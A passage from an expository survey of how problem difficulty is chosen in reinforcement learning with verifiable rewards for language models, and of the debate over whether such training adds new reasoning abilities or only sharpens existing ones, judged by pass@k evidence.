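Problems can also be informative without being worth training on, and the reverse. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin just landed heads or tails. The pass rate is 0.5, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum, but there is nothing to learn. The testing theory formula, a²p(1 − p), rules out such questions because stronger models do no better on them, which makes a zero. Rules that select training problems by p(1 − p) alone leave out a², so they don't rule out these questions.

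The reverse case could be a problem with p = 0.02 that requires combining two skills the model has only used separately. Its Fisher information is about a thirteenth of the maximum. From a single success, the model might still learn a combination that helps with many other problems, while a problem with p = 0.5 might depend on a formula the model will never need again. Fisher information concerns one ability that stays fixed during the test. In training, ability changes with every step, and a problem's value depends on how far the lesson from it carries over to other problems.

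### What active learning found

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples it learns from, usually because paying people to label them is expensive. Its best-known method, uncertainty sampling, follows the same logic as an adaptive test. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) trained a program to sort newswire stories by topic. In each round, they asked a person to label the stories whose estimated probability of belonging to the topic was closest to 0.5. This cut the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 500.

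Active learning can fail badly when the model is uncertain about examples it cannot learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested active learning on questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets. A wide range of selection methods did no better than choosing at random. The methods kept picking groups of questions that the models failed to learn, such as those that required reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it. As the researchers removed more of these outliers, active learning needed fewer examples. The models were uncertain about such questions because they lacked an ability that they could not gain from a few more labels.

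The best choice also depends on how much data the learner will get. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, found that it is best to label typical examples, which resemble many others and tend to be easy, when labels are few, and unusual ones when labels are plentiful. With ten well-chosen labels, an average of one per class, a method that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test. That was a 39.4% improvement on ten labels chosen at random. Borderline cases help a beginner only after it has learned the basic pattern, which suggests that a weak model may do better with problems easier than p = 0.5.

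In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) tried to separate difficulty from learnability directly. They trained a second model on held-out data, then favoured examples on which the main model's error was high but the second model's was low. A high error for both models suggests a wrong label or an unpredictable example, and a low error for the main model suggests that it has already learned the point. On Clothing-1M, a collection of about a million web images with many wrong labels, this method took 18 times fewer training steps than random order and reached 2% higher accuracy.

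Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) argued instead, in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning*, that learning is fastest when the learner is right about 85% of the time. In their model, the learner chooses between two options and is correct with probability Φ(βΔ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, β is the learner's precision, and Δ is how far the example lies from the boundary between the options. Accuracy improves with β at a rate equal to Δ times the height of the normal curve at βΔ. This rate is small for borderline examples, where Δ is small, and for obvious ones, where that height is close to zero. It peaks when βΔ = 1, at which point the learner is right Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time.

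The 85% figure differs from the Rasch model's 50% partly because the Rasch model subtracts difficulty from ability, while Wilson and colleagues multiply precision by distance from the boundary. Their learner would also be right half the time by chance, so it learns nothing at 50% accuracy. The rule assumes two options, gradual learning from feedback, and a single kind of difficulty, so it doesn't justify training on mathematics problems that a model solves 85% of the time. Other kinds of noise give other values (75% for one with frequent extreme errors). The rule does show that the ideal success rate depends on the task and the learner.

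In all these studies, the learner receives the correct answer after a mistake. In RLVR it receives only a pass/fail mark, so trainers have a stronger reason to avoid very hard problems than they do in active learning.

### Choosing medium-difficulty problems during training

DAPO's dynamic sampling is the mildest form of selection because it replaces only the groups that produce no update. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *DAPO* as the last of several changes to GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The AIME 2024 score rose from 42% to 50% when they added it, but the other changes were already in place, so this doesn't measure how much dynamic sampling would add on its own.

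Bae and colleagues compared this rule with stricter ones, using a model with 3 billion parameters, 16 rollouts per problem and five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO averaged 26.3%. Dropping only the all-pass and all-fail groups gave 27.3%, and keeping only problems with observed pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 gave 30.1%. Removing only hard problems or only easy ones gave 23.8% to 25.9%, which was worse than no filtering. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a smaller gain, from 39.6% to 41.8%. Results on individual benchmarks were noisy, and the 10-point gain they report on AIME for the smaller model amounts to three problems.

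When trained on problems with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6, the model also beat ordinary GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many training steps. But a range this narrow excludes many problems that the model has already attempted, and the extra attempts can make the whole run take longer.

Foster and colleagues faced the same trade-off with LILO. For each batch, they had the model attempt about four times as many questions as they needed, eight times each, and trained on those with the highest p(1 − p). In five comparisons, LILO reached the ordinary method's best score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and finished 1.6 to 2.7 points higher. With PPO on competition mathematics, it needed 2.5 times fewer steps, but each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so training was about twice as fast. The increase in time per step was small because generating answers took only a tenth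 of the time in the ordinary run. Where long reasoning makes generation the slowest part of training, attempting four times as many questions could cancel much of the gain.

The experiments also showed limits to what selection could do. On a set of school mathematics problems, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not change the ratio between the two. Foster and colleagues then applied LILO to Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. They still found plenty of questions with high p(1 − p), but training on them hardly improved the model. They suggest that it may have run out of capacity, begun to overfit, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones.

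One way to avoid spending compute on rejected attempts is to predict pass rates in advance, which IRT was built to do. *FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) runs a version of IRT during training. It tracks 32 abilities instead of one and derives them from the text of the problems. It predicts success from the abilities that a problem requires, minus the problem's difficulty. The ability estimates change quickly and the difficulty estimates slowly, so results on one algebra problem can immediately raise the predicted pass rate of others, even those the model has never attempted. This is useful because the training set held 150,000 problems and each step used only 256.

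Duncun and colleagues added these predictions to four existing methods for choosing problems or dividing rollouts among them. They mainly used models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and gave every method the same number of rollouts. (They report a total of 1.44 million, but the steps, problems and rollouts they list multiply to 0.92 million.) The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.3 to 2.9 points higher with these predictions than with the methods' own estimates. In checks on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the gains were 2.1 to 2.8 points. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO scored 37.0%, the DAPO filter 38.8%, and the DAPO filter with FADE's predictions 40.6%. The best combination, which gave more rollouts to problems with predicted pass rates near 0.5 without excluding the others, scored 45.5%.

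Measuring pass rates directly can use up rollouts without improving results. On the weaker 1-billion-parameter model, one method used part of its rollouts to probe problems before each step. Most of the probes failed, and the method scored 12.3%, below the 12.9% of ordinary GRPO. When FADE's predictions replaced the probes, the same method scored 14.1%.

Developers have also used these ideas in a full-scale training run. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Zyphra trained a model with 8 billion parameters, of which about 700 million are active for any one token. One stage used 400 programs that generate puzzles at adjustable levels of difficulty. The team fitted a logistic curve to the model's results on each program's puzzles and set the starting level where the predicted pass rate was 0.5, citing Fisher information as the reason.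 During training, they raised the level by one when the pass rate exceeded 0.7 and lowered it by one when every attempt failed. Lowering the level did not always make the puzzles easy enough, since the model could rarely solve some of them even at level 0.

Between the major stages, Washbourne and colleagues reran the current model on their collections of problems and removed those it now found easy, so the minimum difficulty rose as the model improved. Removing only easy problems had hurt results in the experiments by Bae and colleagues, but Washbourne's team also used dynamic sampling to discard groups in which every attempt failed. The model's score on AIME 2026 rose from 68.3% to 89.1% over the course of reinforcement learning. The report does not separate the effects of the individual stages, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from controlling difficulty.

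The evidence that difficulty selection makes training more efficient is fairly strong, since gains appear across several algorithms and under equal rollout budgets, but the evidence that it makes new problems solvable is much weaker. Bae and colleagues and Foster and colleagues measured pass@1, and Duncun and colleagues averaged the pass rate over eight samples, so the higher final scores that all three report could come entirely from problems the models already sometimes solved. Washbourne and colleagues found that pass@k stayed stable or rose during training where it was not already near its maximum, but they did not run a comparison without difficulty selection.

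A problem that the model always fails can pass such a filter only after practice on other problems has raised the model's pass rate on it. Bae and colleagues found signs of this when they tested the original model on the batches selected during training. It did worse on the later batches than on the earlier ones, although the model in training succeeded on about half of its attempts throughout. They did not report how many of the later problems the original model could not solve at all.

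## The view that training sharpens existing ability and then stops

A verifier can reward only answers that the model produces. When a self-training loop begins, those answers all come from the starting model. After enough cycles, a solution that turned up once in a hundred attempts may turn up in most of them, but one that never turned up earns no reward, so the model doesn't learn it. On this view, the starting model determines which problems the trained model can solve, and training only makes it solve them more reliably, an effect researchers call sharpening.

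Programs that taught themselves Go from scratch kept improving without any such limit. Yue and colleagues argue that language models differ because they choose among vastly more possible outputs, so a model that started from nothing would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes rewards possible by giving the model a strong tendency to write sensible text, but that tendency also restricts what it tries. Most text that departs from it is nonsense, which the verifier marks wrong, so training pushes the model back towards what it was already inclined to write. They make this claim only about current RLVR methods, and think that better exploration, or training in which the model acts repeatedly in an environment and sees the results, might remove the limit.

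### Where the pass@k curves cross

If training gave a model new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the starting model no matter how many attempts each gets. Yue and colleagues tested this on six mathematics benchmarks. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the small competition sets.

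The trained models did better than the starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems on the Minerva benchmark than its trained version. Results were similar for programming and visual reasoning.

The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, gaining one and losing four. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found more losses than gains when they added up results across several models and benchmarks.

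Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held out as a test.

| Training steps | pass@1, training set | pass@256, training set | pass@1, test set | pass@256, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

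Most of the drop in pass@256 on the test set came late. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@256 fell by more than 4 points while pass@1 rose by only 3. Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute such drops to overtraining. The run was also short compared with the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training can narrow the range of problems a model solves and that prolonged training can widen it.

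The same experiments contain some evidence that training does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and Reinforce++ finished about half a point above the starting model at pass@256 on all three problem sets. On the easiest set, all six algorithms finished slightly above the starting model. These gains are too small to suggest new abilities. The lack of any large gain at high k is more consistent across the experiments than a loss is.

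Yue and colleagues also argue from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. They sampled answers to two AIME problems and found that, under the starting model, the trained model's answers had no higher perplexity than the starting model's own more typical answers. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already available to the starting model. But two problems are a small sample, and an average can hide an unlikely but decisive step. If the starting model gave one crucial token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a thousand, that token would raise the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 0.7%.

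### Twenty-nine problems that training appeared to gain

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had apparently learned to solve, since it got them wrong before training and right afterwards. The earlier answers came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved 60% of them within 4 attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

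This is good evidence that the gains came from sharpening, but it provides little evidence about very hard problems. The untrained model's average pass rate on the 29 problems was 23.5%, so ordinary training would have had plenty of successes to learn from. A stricter test would start with problems that the untrained model never solves in hundreds of attempts and check whether training makes any of them solvable.

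Du and colleagues also examined the internal features of a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found that many of those strengthened by training concerned layout, such as line breaks and the markers around a final answer. When they added the directions of the strengthened features to the untrained model's activations, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. That score counts an answer only if it is correct and in the required format. When the researchers ignored the format, the untrained model scored 27.5% and the trained one 30.8%, so the short training had mostly taught the model to present its answers properly.

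The scores had levelled off because the training schedule kept shrinking the learning rate. When Du and colleagues restarted from that point with a constant learning rate and trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose to 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They report no 64-sample test for the longer run, so the gain could still have come from problems the model already sometimes solved. But the result shows that a run can stop improving because of its settings before the model reaches any limit of its own.

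### Why training favours the likeliest solutions

Sharpening explains why a model might not learn to solve new problems, but not why it would lose the ability to solve old ones. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for this loss in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*.

One explanation is that common solutions receive most of the reinforcement. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, the model gives one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and each complete answer is a single option with its own adjustable score. Under REINFORCE, the average push on an option's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average reward is 0.31. The common solution then gets a push of 0.30 × 0.69, or about 0.21, and the rare one gets 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007. The common solution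 gets 30 times the push and gradually crowds out the rare one. The same happens between problems, because those the model often solves supply most of the successes. Nguyen and colleagues call this "winner-take-all".

The other reason is interference. All problems share the same parameters, so an update on one problem changes the model's answers to others. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of another answer is approximately

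learning rate × advantage × (gradient for the trained answer · gradient for the other answer).

The dot product is positive if reinforcing the two answers changes the parameters in similar directions and negative if it changes them in opposing directions. When it is negative, reinforcing one correct answer makes the other less likely. Nguyen and colleagues tracked correct answers that the starting model had given and found that they became steadily less probable during training. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in these probabilities coincided with larger falls in pass@128.

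The correlation doesn't show what causes what. A model that settles on one good solution to a problem gives its other solutions less probability, even if it now solves that problem every time. The Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, answer some questions by writing code and others in prose. Prose was more accurate on the training problems, so the model shifted towards it. On Minerva, code had been more accurate, and the model got worse at the questions for which it had used code.

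Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and tested each on four benchmarks. In 10 of the 12 cases, the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model when both were given the largest number of attempts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, pass@1 rose from 7.0% to 14.1% while pass@1024 fell from 67.6% to 58.6%.

The same paper introduces a method, SELF, that avoids most of the damage. SELF trains only on problems where the model's greedy answer is wrong, and it penalizes the model for forgetting answers that the starting model gave. At the largest number of attempts, SELF beat GRPO in all 12 cases and the starting model in 9, while its pass@1 never fell more than about two points below GRPO's. SELF uses no solutions from outside the model, so a model that learns from its own answers evidently doesn't have to lose problems it could solve before.

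*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that training is most likely to make a model lose the ability to solve problems it initially solved only through repeated sampling. The paper recommends keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems while sharpening it on the rest.

### Hard problems in loops that imitate correct answers

Loops that fine-tune a model on its correct answers, as STaR does, have a simpler version of the same bias. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, a problem it solves 90% of the time supplies an average of 7.2 training examples, while a problem it solves 5% of the time supplies 0.4. The easier problem therefore counts 18 times as much in the next round.

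Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text, answered correctly. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.) The problems were balanced across five levels of difficulty, but 51.1% of the model's correct answers came from the easiest level and almost none from the hardest.

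Over five rounds, problems that the model solved on every attempt took up a growing share of the training data, and problems that it solved on only one attempt in four took up a shrinking share. Answers to the hardest problems also became 56.5% shorter. A model trained with 16 attempts per problem scored 3.89 points higher than one trained with 4 in the first round, but slightly lower by the fifth.

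Part of the remedy was to repeat the rarer successes until every solved problem appeared equally often. With eight attempts per problem, the ordinary loop raised the test score from 23.7% to 42.8%, and the version with repetition reached 45.7%. Counting every correct answer weights problems by their pass rates, much as maximizing p does. Giving each solved problem equal weight moves the loop closer to maximizing log p. But a problem with no correct answers still contributes nothing, because it has no successes to repeat.

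Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, found similar limits with three older models on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. They fine-tuned each model on reference solutions, then trained it for several rounds on its own answers. They tested imitation and learning from pairs of right and wrong answers, both separately and combined. Improvement generally levelled off after four or five rounds.

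In later rounds, Mistral-7B solved some problems that the first-round model had failed. Given 64 attempts, the first-round model solved nearly all of these problems. As in the test on 29 problems, "failed" meant one wrong greedy answer, so many of them may not have been very hard for the model. Both right and wrong answers also became less varied with each round.

They then trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Training on pairs of right and wrong answers improved the overall score, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. They call this pattern "self-improvement reversal" because the average score can rise while other abilities decline.

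### What a score of zero can and cannot establish

Most of this evidence depends on counting a problem as unsolvable if every attempt fails. If all n attempts fail, we can be 95% confident that the pass rate is below roughly 3/n, but we can't conclude that it is zero. That upper limit is about 4.6% after 64 attempts, 1.2% after 256 and 0.3% after 1,024.

A model that seems to have lost the ability to solve a problem during training may only solve it less often. If training cuts the pass rate from 2% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 40%. The problem would then be counted as unsolved in most such tests, although the model can still solve it. Similarly, a starting model with a pass rate of 0.5% fails all 256 attempts 28% of the time, so a problem that seems to have become solvable through training may be one the starting model could already solve.

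A limit on answer length can also produce false failures, as it did in Verma's Countdown run. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) found that raising the token limit could change pass@64 by more than 50 points. A comparison between two models can therefore be badly misleading if one writes much longer answers than the other.

Lucky guesses create the opposite error, especially in tests with few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. An untrained model given 8,192 attempts per problem solved every problem at least once. Guessing uniformly among the 30 answers would solve a problem within 128 attempts about 99% of the time, so the model's perfect score is not evidence of reasoning.

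Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if the model's pass rate on it reaches a chosen threshold. On a harder version of the probability test, the untrained model did well when the threshold was below 1% and much worse when it was 2.5%. Across five kinds of problem, it reached a pass rate of at least 20% on 14.9% of the problems, compared with 22.7% for a model trained with GRPO. Using a threshold measures usefulness better than pass@k at large k, but these results do little to refute the sharpening view, because its supporters already agree that training makes a model more reliable.

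Yue and colleagues checked more directly by reading the starting model's reasoning on GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Of 25 such problems, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the same was true of 5 out of 6 problems, after they set aside one unclear case. The samples are small, but the results make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the starting model's successes on these tests.

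Checking by hand is slow, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. An AI model judges the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues tested such judges by changing one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. On current models, CoT-pass@k was only 4.1 points below pass@k on average, but the tests of the judges suggest that a small gap doesn't prove the reasoning is sound.

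This view also depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed, because with unlimited attempts a language model would eventually write a correct solution to almost any problem that has one. Yue and colleagues accept this, and base their argument on the starting models succeeding within 128 to 1,024 attempts. The claim that the ability was already there is meaningful at that scale, but it would tell us almost nothing about what training can achieve if the starting model needed a billion attempts to solve a problem.

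### Whether small gains compound over long tasks

Critics reply that even if training only sharpens existing ability, the effect on long tasks could be enormous. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. At 99%, it does so 82% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a task that it could not have completed before in any practical number of attempts.

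Proponents of the sharpening view reply that such growth still has a limit. Once the model performs every step it knows almost perfectly, it has little left to gain, and it still cannot complete a 20-step task if it cannot perform one of the steps. The loop may also struggle to produce the improvement at all. If the model passes the full task once in a million attempts, it gets almost no successes to learn from, so it has to practise the steps on shorter tasks and then transfer the skill to the full task.

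Even if training only sharpens existing ability, the ceiling could be very high. Many valuable tasks are long sequences of familiar steps, and a model that performs each step reliably could do far more than one that succeeds at each step half the time. The crossing curves show that this benefit did not outweigh the loss of variety on the competition problems that Yue and colleagues tested, but those problems are short compared with a day of programming or research.

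Compounding can also make pass@k misleading as evidence of new abilities. In the 20-step example, the starting model would have about a 0.1% chance of completing the task within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model would usually complete it within a few. A researcher comparing the two would conclude that training had made an unsolvable problem solvable, when it had only made familiar steps more reliable.

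## The view that the limit moves as the model improves

A self-training loop needs problems that the current model sometimes solves. The starting model determines which problems those are, but only for the first step. As training improves the model, it starts to solve some of them every time, and they stop being useful. It also starts to occasionally solve problems that it almost never solved before. Supporters of this view think the sharpening argument is mistaken because it relies on the limit staying fixed.

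The Rasch model shows how the limit could move. A problem seven points above the model's ability has a pass rate of about 0.1%, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. If practice on easier problems raises the model's ability by 2.4 points, the pass rate on the hard problem rises to 1%, and 7.7% of groups contain a success. Another 2.4 points raise the pass rate to 10% and the share of groups with a success to 57%. By then the model solves the hard problem often enough to learn from it, even though it has learned almost nothing from that problem directly.

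The limit moves only if practice raises a general ability, instead of teaching only the practised problems, and the training set includes problems of intermediate difficulty. The model's starting ability matters too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues accept that training can raise the probability of a correct solution from negligible to noticeable, but they doubt that RLVR could elicit advanced reasoning from a model as weak as GPT-2.

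### Why one success in eight counts as solved

Yue and colleagues based much of their case for sharpening on the fall in pass@256 during training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary training would lower pass@256 even if the model were learning to solve new problems.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts. If its pass rate really is 1/8, then pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which falls short of 1 by about one part in 700 trillion. Further training can make the model more reliable on that problem, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256. In general, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

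k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

For k = 256, this rate is 256 at p = 0, about 20 at p = 0.01 and 0.0005 at p = 0.05. GRPO learns only from groups with at least one success, so nearly all its updates go to problems that already count as solved under pass@256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call such updates overtraining with respect to pass@256. These updates still concentrate the model's attempts on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make other problems harder to solve.

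One success in eight gives only an estimate of the pass rate. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 produces at least one success in eight rollouts 7.7% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. To allow for this, the researchers averaged the formula over all the pass rates that could have produced each result, treating every pass rate as equally likely beforehand. The average is 8.7 after no successes and 0.27 after one. Problems with no observed successes account for 97% of the total across the nine possible results.

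Their own training run fits this account. Over 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems, the share that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. But on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, the last 15 passes made the model barely more reliable and narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

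### Problems that entered and left the solvable set

Tracking individual problems should reveal any gains that these losses mask. On three benchmarks kept out of training, Chen, Zheng and colleagues found 265 problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. They then gave later versions of the model 256 attempts at the same problems.

| Correct answers in 256 attempts | After 2 passes | After 20 passes |
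|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 of 265 | 38 of 265 |
| At least 2 | 27 of 265 | 17 of 265 |
| At least 5 | 3 of 265 | 3 of 265 |

Luck could explain many of these gains. If a problem's pass rate hasn't changed, a single correct answer is as likely to turn up in the first 256 attempts as in the second 256. The chance that every correct answer falls in the second batch roughly halves with each additional one, from 50% for one correct answer to 3% for five and less than 1% for seven. Across the six versions of the model the researchers tested, 134 of the 265 problems yielded a correct answer at least once, but only 11 ever yielded five or more and 4 yielded seven or more.

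Even these figures are slightly too high, because a few of 265 problems will look convincing by chance. A second batch of 256 attempts by the untrained model would show more directly how many problems enter by luck. Formatting may also inflate the figures. The tracking data imply a pass@256 of 71% for the starting model on OlympiadBench, but the paper's main results give 78.5%. The scoring for the main results accepts a correct answer in any marked box in the response, which may explain the difference. If so, the starting model had already solved some of the problems that the tracking counted as unsolved.

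The losses were larger than the gains. After 20 passes, the model failed all 256 attempts on 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model had solved, and the starting model had solved 32 of those 152 at least five times. The tracking supports a modest version of the claim, that ordinary training lets the model solve a small number of new problems but leaves it failing on a larger number it used to solve. The model never trained on any of these problems, so the real gains must have come from training on other problems.

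### Training only on the failures

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also trained versions of the model, each only on problems with a set number of successes in eight rollouts: none, one, four or eight. Problems with no successes could still produce updates because the researchers gave every wrong answer a fixed penalty. The version trained on these problems finished with a higher pass@256 than the starting model on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to produce larger declines.

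This doesn't show that the model learned from problems it could never solve. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, yet its pass@256 on that problem is 99.9998%. The model could probably already solve many of the "failed" problems with more attempts. The penalty may also have raised pass@256 simply by making the model's attempts more varied.

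The researchers then built a practical method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), on the same reasoning. It gives most weight to problems with no successes in eight, less to those with one, two or three, and none to the rest. It also reduces the weight of correct answers to 30% of normal. These are the results on AIME 2025:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
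| REINFORCE | 10.4% | 22.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 9.9% | 32.0% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the pass@256 column corresponds to 16, 15, 14 and 19 solved problems. The researchers trained each method once, and a difference of three problems could easily change in a second run. On the other three benchmarks, BBG's pass@256 was between 0 and 0.4 points above the starting model's. These results are better evidence that a loop can preserve a model's ability to solve problems than that it can extend that ability to new ones.

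BBG was also somewhat less reliable than GRPO, with pass@1 lower by 1.9 points on a standard mathematics test, 2.5 points on OlympiadBench and 0.9 points on AIME. All of these experiments used one training set and models with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

### Discovery, then sharpening, at a trillion parameters

A much larger run suggests that both sides may be right at different times. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with about 63 billion parameters active per token. They started from a pretrained model, showed it no worked solutions, and used 16 rollouts per question. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening".

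The early rise counts against the claim that the starting model sets the limit, at least if 1,024 attempts are the measure of what it can do. The levelling off supports the prediction that growth stops, and most of the later improvement looks like the sharpening that Yue and colleagues describe. But the curve doesn't show what caused either phase. The researchers raised the maximum answer length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during this stage, so some of the early growth may have occurred because the model had more room to reason. Growth may have levelled off partly because the test had few solvable problems left.

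Tang and colleagues go further and call the knowledge a model gains in pretraining a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Their evidence is indirect. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a model with 104 billion parameters reached 72% after 5,200. This shows that a stronger starting model can reach a higher score, but not that either model had reached a limit set by its pretraining.

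On the smaller model, variants of GRPO that give more weight to improbable tokens reduced the share of groups in which every rollout failed much faster than ordinary GRPO did, though training became less stable. The algorithm, as well as the starting model, therefore affects how quickly the model begins to solve hard problems.

### Whether longer training helps

Most of the experiments behind the sharpening view used short runs, and NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) tested long ones. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The team started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following in eight successive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU hours in total.

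Part of the recipe puts the idea of a moving limit into practice. A penalty for drifting from the starting point increasingly holds a model back as it improves, so the NVIDIA team periodically reset the penalty to measure drift from a recent copy of the model. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, and on several harder puzzle categories the model often made no meaningful progress.

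ProRL's developers concluded that prolonged training had expanded the range of problems the model could solve. To check this, Wu, Xuan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ProRL, gave the starting and trained models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts they plotted. Elsewhere the lead disappeared. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, training had raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. Across all the tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

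Longer training with the same settings eventually stopped helping. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. With 16 rollouts per problem, its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.1 and then slipped to 62.0. With 512, it reached 63.0 and was still rising, and the code and puzzle scores rose by about two points. The larger groups also raised the share of samples usable for training from 41% to 62%. The levelling off had therefore come partly from the settings. The scores are pass@1-style, however, and on a few benchmarks neither method made consistent progress.

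*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* argues on theoretical grounds that the range of solvable problems would shrink at first and grow with longer training. Training first strengthens the successful steps that the model already takes often. Once their probabilities are close to 1, they can't rise much further, and a better but rarer step can start to catch up whenever the model happens to sample it. Tang and colleagues saw the range grow at first but not later, and in the overtraining study new problems also became solvable mostly near the beginning. The predicted pattern could occur in a long run, but neither of these runs showed it.

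### Puzzles that the starting model never solved

The clearest case of growth comes from puzzles that Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed to be unfamiliar to models. *RL Grokking Recipe* introduces a set of programming tasks called DELTA. Some come from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

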